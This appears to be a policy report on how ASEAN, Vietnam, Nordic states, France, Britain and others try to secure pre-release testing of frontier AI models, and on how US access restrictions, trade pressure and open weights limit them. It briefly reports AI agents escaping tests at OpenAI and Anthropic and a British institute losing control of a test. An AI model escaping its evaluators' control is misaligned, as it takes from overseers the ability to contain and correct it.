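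JETRO's forecast fits ASEAN's past practice better, and so far it also fits the plans for carrying out the agreement. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible first projects, but did not mention AI testing.

DEFA could still help. Gan explained that countries that are ready can start an initiative and others can join later, so two or three members could recognise each other's AI tests without waiting for all eleven. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and could put such a project on the agenda, though its stated plans are more about using AI than testing it. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that the country wants to offer shared AI tools to the region's firms.

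Trade agreements can also restrict testing, because many stop governments from demanding a product's source code as a condition of sale. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, by ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN, notes that newer agreements allow exceptions, including for oversight of algorithms and for conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard). A state that might want to inspect a model's internal workings, and not only its answers, needs such an exception.

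### Vietnam's law

In December 2025, without waiting for a regional rule, Vietnam's National Assembly passed the first comprehensive AI law in ASEAN, which took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers must show that high-risk systems meet the required standards before anyone uses them, and for some of these systems an outside body must certify this. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam. Systems that were already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

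The law mainly regulates how people use AI, so a frontier model faces the strictest duties only when somebody builds it into a high-risk system. Even so, it gives companies a reason to want a regional test, and they had no such reason when all of ASEAN's texts were voluntary. If Thailand and Indonesia write laws with their own certificates, the region will have separate approvals for AI, like those it spent years removing for cosmetics. The three governments would find it easier to agree on test reports before each has built its own system.

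### Working with Japan and China

Japan is ASEAN's most natural partner in testing because it has its own testing institute and belongs to the International Network. In the January statement, the two sides also agreed to map ASEAN's generative AI guide to the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, issued under Japan's leadership. On 17 November 2026, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a new partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026). Japan can offer methods and trained staff, while ASEAN can offer speakers of languages for which Japan's institute would otherwise have to hire translators.

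Cooperation with China is broader and focuses less on testing. The joint plan for 2026 covers policy alignment, digital infrastructure, open-source technology and security. The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that in November Malaysia asked for closer work with China on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a joint test of how they behave in Malay or Vietnamese would cost little and would give both sides something specific to discuss.

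ASEAN also has digital plans for 2026 with the United States, the EU, South Korea, India and Russia, and most of these plans mention AI. With so many partners, members may find it easier to map their guides onto all the partners' frameworks than to choose one partner's test. That would avoid offending any of them, but it would give developers nothing new to do.

### A jar of face cream and an AI model

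ASEAN's experience with cosmetics is encouraging only if AI models resemble cosmetics in the ways that mattered.

| | Cosmetic | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | One formula until the maker changes it | New versions every few weeks or months, plus changes to tools, filters and instructions |
| Hazards | Known well enough to list ingredients | Partly unknown, and experts disagree about how to measure them |
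| Getting a sample | An inspector buys a jar | Anyone can use the public version, but only the developer can switch off the safeguards |
| Local company | An importer notifies the authority and keeps the safety file | Often none, because the developer serves users from abroad |
| Foreign text to copy | An EU directive with decades of use behind it | The EU's voluntary Code, published in 2025 |
| Remedy | Take the product off the shelves | Block the service, or tell local businesses to stop using it |

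The biggest practical difference between cosmetics and AI may be that an AI service can reach users without an importer. ASEAN's cosmetics system works without a regional regulator because a company in each country holds the safety file and is responsible for the product. When someone in Manila opens a chatbot that runs in an American data centre, there may be no such company in the Philippines. Vietnam is trying to create one by requiring a local contact point.

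Companies that build AI applications on foreign models are already in much the same position as importers. The Thai authorities, for example, can require a bank with such a chatbot to keep test results on file. But this approach has the same limit as Singapore's tools, because the bank cannot test the underlying model with its safeguards removed.

Frequent changes to AI models weaken the comparison further. A laboratory report on a kettle holds for as long as the factory makes the same kettle. A test of a model may be out of date the next day if the developer changes the model's hidden instructions, and the public may not know that anything has changed.

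### What a mutually recognised AI test would need

Suppose Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam want to accept each other's tests of whether an AI assistant refuses to help with bank fraud. The agreement on electrical goods suggests most of what they would have to settle:

1. The subject. They define bank fraud in the same way and decide which assistants need the test.
2. The method. They fix the number of prompts, the settings and the grading, and native speakers check each language. Otherwise their scores could differ as much as the three institutes' did in the International Network's pilot.
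3. The testers. Each country lists the laboratories it trusts, and some outside body checks their competence.
4. The version. The report states exactly which model, filters and instructions the laboratory tested.
5. The expiry. They agree on which changes require a new test and set a date after which the report lapses anyway.
6. The duty to accept. Each government promises not to repeat the test.
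7. The way out. A government may refuse a report if it has evidence of danger, and it has to tell the others why.

Members don't have to include the pass mark on the list. Under the electrical agreement, they accept a laboratory's report but can still issue their own certificates. Malaysia could accept a Thai report showing that an assistant refused 96% of fraud requests, then decide for itself whether 96% is enough. Governments that have to agree by consensus would find this much easier than a common seal, and the developer would still avoid two of the three tests.

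Mutual recognition also creates a problem that separate national tests don't, because a developer could try several laboratories and submit the best result. A hypothetical model that refuses 94% of fraud requests should fail if the pass mark is 95%. But in a test with 156 prompts, the number the International Network used for agents in each language, it would pass by luck about 28% of the time. If the developer tried ten laboratories that each wrote fresh prompts, the model's chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.72^10, or about 96%.

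A larger test makes a lucky pass less likely but doesn't rule it out. With 1,600 prompts, the size of Singapore's Litmus set, the model would pass by luck only about 5% of the time, but ten attempts would still give it roughly a 40% chance of passing at least once. The three governments would therefore also need a rule that the developer registers each test before it starts and that all three receive every result. Kettle sellers can benefit less from luck because repeated tests of the same kettle give much the same result.

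Fraud is a good place for ASEAN to start testing because the region has a serious problem with online scams, its ministers already cooperate against them, and testers need no special access to a model. Testing whether models can help someone make biological weapons would be a poor choice, since few ASEAN members have the experts and none can make a developer switch off a model's safeguards.

### Other blocs outside Europe

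No other regional bloc outside Europe appears to have a shared test for AI models, though several have useful experience assessing or certifying goods together. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it is a plan for national policies and has no testing system to support it. African regulators have gone further with medicines. Since 2013 a group of southern African countries has assessed applications jointly, after which each government makes its own decision, and a treaty creating an African Medicines Agency came into force in 2021. The Gulf states have a single seal, the Gulf Conformity Mark, for toys and some electrical goods. The Caribbean's arrangement may suit the smallest states best. Its regional health agency checks that a medicine is the same product that a trusted foreign regulator has already approved, then recommends it to member states. A similar office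 for AI could check whether the model on sale in Barbados is the version that a larger country tested, which would take far fewer experts than testing it again.

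## Joint declarations by governments and companies

A government without a binding law, a testing institute or a regional bloc can still write a declaration and ask others to sign it. Declarations are soft law, so a developer faces no penalty for ignoring one. Middle powers have led several declarations on AI testing since 2023. Those from autumn 2026 are too recent to judge by their results, but the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 have a track record.

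### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted an AI summit at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The twenty included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Mistral AI, Cohere and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They agreed to:

- assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
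- set thresholds above which the risk would be intolerable
- not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds
- publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025

The companies promised less on outside testing, saying only that they would consider external evaluations "as appropriate" from independent testers, their home governments and other bodies those governments approved. This gave an institute in Norway or Kenya no right to test an American model.

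### Who kept the promise

In late 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments. The other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, were not in the count.

The Seoul commitments can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, which is good evidence that the commitments prompted them to publish. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took six months to publish one.

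Amazon also reported in July 2025 that it had tested whether its Nova Premier model could help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It concluded that the model was safe to release under the commitments it had made for the Paris summit. Developers rarely connect a test to a promise so directly. This looks like the third step of adoption, in which a company runs a test it would not otherwise have run, though Amazon might have done some of this testing anyway.

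Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capability at which they would pause development.

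The companies never agreed to SaferAI's criteria, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company kept 35% of its promises. But they did agree to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and vague thresholds make it hard to tell when a company has broken its promise to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI also said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

Critics have used the commitments to embarrass companies, with some success. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before it published the model's safety information. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and no official body existed to decide who was right.

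In September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Most of the leading developers are based in the state. California's legislators noted that publishing such frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently. New York passed a similar law, and the EU's Code of Practice also requires its signatories to have a framework.

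METR and Anthropic had developed the idea in 2023. South Korea and Britain persuaded more companies to adopt it and set a deadline. The commitments probably made California's law easier to pass, since a legislature meets less resistance when it requires what companies have already promised to do.

### The Hiroshima Process

Japan used its presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, to write a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 published the code in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. The code's eleven actions include internal and independent external testing before and after release. Japan then founded a Friends Group for other governments to support the code. The group launched in May 2024 with 49 member countries and regions, most of which had no part in the drafting.

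Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire on how they follow the code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had responded by September 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. This is the second step of adoption, reporting in the form a text sets out. The answers make companies easier to compare, but the OECD doesn't audit them, and a company can complete the questionnaire by describing what it already does.

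### Norway and Finland's call

In September 2026, after the summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, Norway and Finland launched a declaration of their own. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
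2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed the call on 21 September, along with the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main absentees. Norway and Finland are norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense,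 but they had persuaded about a tenth of the world's states and neither of the two most important, the United States and China.

Five of the International Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Britain and the United States, which have the most experience testing unreleased models, did not sign.

The leaders asked companies to develop protocols that include mandatory testing, but did not specify who would make it mandatory or promise to pass laws themselves. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, so they already have a binding testing duty under the AI Act. The other twelve could show their commitment to mandatory testing by passing laws. Kenya, whose president signed the call, has a bill ready.

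The leaders addressed companies but invited only other countries' leaders to endorse the text, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to accept or refuse it.

### Who signed the Paris Call

France did not join the Nordic call, which Le Monde Informatique covered under the headline *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together at a meeting of about 50 people, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

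Published lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ because governments kept updating them. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the day of the meeting, lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine.

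The Canadian and Dutch governments both list Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada also lists Sakana AI of Japan, which the Dutch government omits without explanation. Most of these companies are not frontier developers. For example, Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, and Synthesia makes video-generation software.

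*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and neither official list includes Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Zhipu had all signed in Seoul, so France did worse on this measure than South Korea and Britain had two years earlier.

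### From "mandatory" to "where appropriate"

The Paris Call contains much softer language on testing than the Nordic one:

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Governments ask companies to act | Governments and companies commit themselves |
| Testing before release | "Mandatory" | No specific promise |
| Outside evaluators | Should have "sufficient access" | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
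| Publishing results | Transparent safety protocols and shared incident reports | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository |
| International body | Explore a new one | Build on existing networks, including the International Network |

Developers also qualified their promise to allow outside evaluation with the phrase "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Companies that already use outside testers can therefore carry on as before, while others can argue that they have no existing arrangement to follow. The phrase closely resembles wording already in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, fairly summarises the promise as a commitment to permit "some independent testing".

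Elsewhere in the text, all the signatories go further and commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. This could matter a good deal in the EU, which has such an authority, but it means little where the authorities have set no standard. The text also does not specify which country's standards apply to a model used worldwide.

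The companies accepted some commitments that go beyond testing finished products. They promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, two stages where foreign governments have little leverage.

Small differences between the official versions suggest that verification was a sensitive subject. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas where the participants want immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. The omission could also be an editing mistake. None of the versions explains how anyone would verify a company's claims.

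### Is a weak common text worth having?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc's report notes the absence of shared risk limits. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, so Paris was a chance to get some of what it wanted.

Eight days after the meeting, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a "Critical" cyber rating. SecureBio and AISI had both tested the model, consistent with OpenAI's promise on outside evaluation. But the signatories had not agreed on what level of cyber ability would be too dangerous to release, or on which safeguards would make it acceptable, so OpenAI decided both for itself. A common limit would have given the governments grounds to object if OpenAI's safeguards fell short, or given the public a better reason to trust the launch if they met it.

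Supporters of the Paris Call can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have signed a text with fixed limits. Governments also lack the shared measurements needed to enforce a limit, as the International Network found when three institutes gave one model three different scores. The Paris Call at least commits companies and governments to work on a common evaluation framework, and it names loss of control as one of the risks to test for. Campaigners and legislators can quote it later, as they quoted the Seoul commitments.

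Governments that don't sign at first may also join later. In 2018 Macron launched another Paris Call, on cybersecurity, which both governments and companies could sign. The United States did not join until 2021, under a new administration.

Seoul's success weakens the case for patience, because it depended on companies having to publish a document by a set date. The Paris Call has no deadline for its framework, standard format or repository, so nobody can show that a signatory is late. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that even the White House accord of September now has dates, with the first measures due by 31 December. Companies could also cite "existing practices" to resist a government that later asks for more.

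### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain has pursued a broader and looser text. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then drafted ten principles in confidential talks with the leaders and published them on 4 December.

*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises all ten principles, and none of the summaries mentions testing. The closest are the principles that caution at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The organisers state in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) that they did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation.

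It isn't clear whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation describes people from these companies and Amazon as participants who contributed to the principles, and its announcement has no list of signatories. Google and Amazon took part after staying out of the Paris Call, which is unsurprising because the principles require much less of them.

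### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 could help bring in the United States and China, which are both G20 members but are missing from the Nordic and French texts. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at their summit in Manchester. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), Britain is proposing a "Manchester Compact" that covers outside safety checks, incident reporting and people's ability to step in.

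The G20 works by consensus, so American or Chinese opposition could sink the plan. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, warns that Britain needs both countries on board. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain might get round this objection by relying on existing testers, such as AISI and its American counterpart. The summit is also not until November 2027, which Burnham reportedly considers too long to wait (Thesis9, 2026, *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?*).

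A parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models as one of the main gaps in British policy. Shortly afterwards, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government was putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law. Britain may therefore ask the G20 to support independent checks that it can't require under its own law.

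### What would show that the new texts worked

By early December 2026 the autumn's declarations had reached the first step of adoption at most:

| Text | Step reached | Action by developers that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | None, as no developer has signed | Giving evaluators from the signatory countries their first access to unreleased models |
| Paris Call | 1 (signing) | Publishing results in the shared format, or bringing in outside testers for the first time |
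| Dumfries House Principles | 1 at most | Changing or delaying a release and citing a principle as the reason |
| Manchester Compact | No agreed text yet | American and Chinese developers accepting independent checks before release |

Some developers' behaviour would reveal more than others' about whether the declaration had an effect. OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside evaluators before the Paris meeting, so continuing to do so would be little evidence of one. It would be stronger evidence if a signatory that had never published independent tests of dangerous capabilities began doing so after November 2026. For the Nordic call, a good sign would be Anthropic giving an unreleased model to Simula, the Norwegian centre that has so far assessed only the company's system card.

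The Paris signatories could make their text easier to judge by setting a deadline for the shared repository and naming the companies that miss it. SaferAI, a civil society group that endorsed the Paris Call, counted the Seoul frameworks and could do the same count again.

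## Limits set by the companies that hold the models and their home governments

A foreign government that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's consent, and the developer may need permission from its own government. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had tested them. The administration reversed course within weeks. But if the US government can interrupt access for the best-funded institute of its kind, no other country's access is secure either.

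### The request to keep models from Britain

Politico first reported the request on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed it the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for models that are good at hacking, because defenders need time to fix the flaws these models can find. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) connects the request to the White House's concern about the cyber risks of more capable models. AISI had lost control of one of its own tests in July, but the official did not give that as a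 reason.

The official also described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model. If so, nobody had enforced it consistently. Sandle reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said over the summer that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

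It isn't clear when the White House made the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, dates it to September and writes that it led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released that model on 1 September, so either the request came earlier or Anthropic had another reason. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the American government to expand access at home and abroad, so officials already had some say over who received it.

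Anthropic appears to have complied, at least for Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed this, and OpenAI declined to comment, so there is no firm public evidence that OpenAI withheld anything.

The request does less harm when a model is sold to the general public, because AISI can test the public version like any other customer. But it still cannot warn the developer before launch or test the model with its safeguards off. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to approved users, so AISI could not test it as a customer either.

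On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. Butcher attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could once again give Britain early access without going against the administration. The change gave Britain no right to receive models, but AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2 in November show that both companies shared them.

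Britain had a cabinet minister to lobby for it, a close intelligence alliance with the United States and an institute whose findings American companies use. Few small states have any of these. A law requiring a British test before sale would not have fully protected Britain either. The companies would have faced contradictory demands from two governments and might have launched later in Britain.

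The EU's approach is less exposed to this kind of request because its Code of Practice lets developers choose their own qualified evaluators, who can be American. The White House could keep a model from AISI without stopping an American non-profit from testing it for the EU. In that case, however, European experts might learn about the model only from the developer's report.

### Export controls and approved users

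In June 2026 the American government had gone much further, with an export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations first.

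Jones reports that the Commerce Department worried that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Because of that concern, two frontier models came off the market worldwide, the kind of result middle powers hope their own tests will have. The American government could bring this about because it can give Anthropic a direct order.

The US government has also influenced releases less formally. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to users the government had approved. In June the president signed an order creating nominally voluntary reviews of new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* adds that companies would need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners.

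A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a developer that has just seen the government block a rival's models has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an order.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) anticipated this situation a year earlier, pointing out that middle powers control neither the computing power nor the models they need, so their access depends on the great powers' foreign and trade policies. If those powers withhold their best models, other countries will have to prove both useful and trustworthy to gain access, for instance by running secure data centres and preventing leaks. An institute that asks for an unreleased model must meet much the same standard.

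### Washington's own testing norm

The American government is also building its own system for testing models. In May 2026 its testing institute signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers that already submit models to their own government may see less need for a foreign test, unless it covers something new.

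Other countries would find this system hard to copy or connect to, because the administration kept its testing framework private and briefed only invited companies. An institute in Singapore or Kenya, for example, could not align its tests with the framework without seeing it. Semafor reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the system a "de facto licensing regime".

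The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is more public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed four commitments that had no dates. In December they agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
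| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The White House's joint commitment with AI companies is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Measured against the six decisions in an evaluation norm, it brings in an outsider but lets the company choose the tests, the pass mark and what happens afterwards. The administration has not explained how it will check that companies comply. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the commitment as a path to self-regulation but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

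Google and Meta signed this accord but not the Paris Call six weeks later. They may have had several reasons, but companies have more to gain from pleasing their own government than France's.

If the accord's auditors produce detailed reports, a small state could ask to see them instead of commissioning its own. If they produce only a short statement that a company has good controls, the company may use it to refuse requests for anything more. Governments would do well to ask for access to the reports now, while the companies are still writing the auditors' contracts.

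### Trade pressure

The Trump administration has used trade talks to attack foreign rules on technology companies. Canada had passed a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and American firms would have paid much of it. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, and the talks resumed. Despite the concession, Trump ended the talks again in October over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

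In August 2025 Trump extended the threat to every country with digital taxes, laws or regulations that he considered discriminatory. He warned of new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. A testing rule costs companies far less than a tax, so it may provoke less anger, but the threat was broad enough to cover both. The threat also puts a government in a difficult position at home, because a tariff hits particular exporters, who will complain loudly, while the benefits of safer AI are spread thinly across the population.

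Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists other measures Washington could take if middle powers built up AI capacity together. It could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security alliances to discourage countries from joining the effort. These are forecasts, but the paper also describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026.

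The draft letter concerns Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. It warns that countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, though the draft doesn't name China. Read broadly, the warning could also cover a coalition of middle powers with its own AI tests. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

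### Products that arrive late

Developers can also pressure a regulator by keeping products out of its market. In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring its AI features, Apple Intelligence, to iPhones in the EU that year, and blamed European competition rules. The features reached EU iPhones the following spring.

Meta said in July 2024 that, because of unpredictable regulation, it would not release its next image-interpreting models in the EU. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence did not allow companies or individuals based in the EU to use the image models directly. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models.

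Apple's dispute was about making its products work with those of rivals, and Meta's was mainly about training on personal data, so neither company was objecting to a safety test. Both also had an incentive to exaggerate the problem, since disappointed customers put pressure on regulators. But both cases show that a large company will give up part of a market of 450 million people for months, and it would probably give up a country of five million more readily.

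A testing rule is less likely to cause such a delay if a developer can meet it with a test it has already run. The risk is greatest when a government demands a new test in the last few weeks before a launch, because the company can launch on time everywhere else and launch in that country later.

### Chinese developers and open weights

Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download these models, whether or not a foreign government has tested them. AISI found in July that the best of them are only months behind closed frontier models on cyber tasks. If American developers agree to restrict a dangerous capability, a model with a similar capability may be free to download within a year.

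Governments have more influence over an app than over model weights that anyone can download. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights. South Korea had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February and restored them in April, after changing its privacy practices. Korea had this influence because the service relied on app stores and user accounts, but it could not recall the weights either.

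The Chinese government sets a testing norm for the country's developers. Since 2023, companies in China have needed a security assessment before launching a public AI service that could influence opinion. Official guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It tells companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When staff check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.

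These tests mainly check the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking. They also cover services for the Chinese public, not what someone in Brazil does with downloaded weights. A Brazilian regulator can still regulate the local companies that build products on a Chinese model, and can test the model without anyone's permission.

Open-weight models also give small states a little bargaining power. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models cost very little to obtain, so a country has an alternative if an American company stays away. But a strict test would make the country less safe if it drove away a carefully tested American model and people switched to an untested Chinese one.

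### Too few testers

The United States wants to review new models first, but it has given its testing institute little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the institute's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's AISI receives. The American institute has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research, and its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials.

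If every foreign institute has to wait for the small American one, a slow review there could use up the few weeks that outsiders normally get to test a model before launch. Other countries also learn nothing from tests whose results the American institute keeps to itself. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees its weakness as a problem.

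Private evaluators also work under tight constraints. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research and called its work preliminary. METR had access to the model for ten business days, half the time the EU's Code suggests, and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work. A new institute in a small country can hardly expect better conditions than a well-known American evaluator gets.

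Demand for evaluators is growing quickly. All six companies in the White House accord have to hire an auditor by the same date, Illinois requires an audit every year, and the EU's Code calls for outside evaluators. This should attract more people to the field in time, but for now a small state has to compete for experts with companies that can pay far more.

### Leicht's case for giving up on frontier developers

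In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He addresses AI safety campaigners, but his argument applies equally to governments. He counts rules on what companies may sell as such attempts, because a rule for an important market can force a developer to change how it builds its models.

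He argues first that these attempts don't work. He accepts that the EU's rules on general-purpose models are the strongest part of the AI Act, and that the Code is an effective way to apply them. But he expects enforcement to fail as soon as it becomes a real burden on developers, because they can then ask the American government to intervene. He also doubts that the Code adds enough to California's transparency law to justify the effort.

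Leicht expects the problem to get worse. Laws with effects abroad spread most easily when officials negotiate them quietly and companies build their compliance systems before politicians notice. He thinks the EU's data protection law benefited from this, but that AI is now too prominent for AI laws to spread the same way. He also doesn't expect a Democratic president to welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

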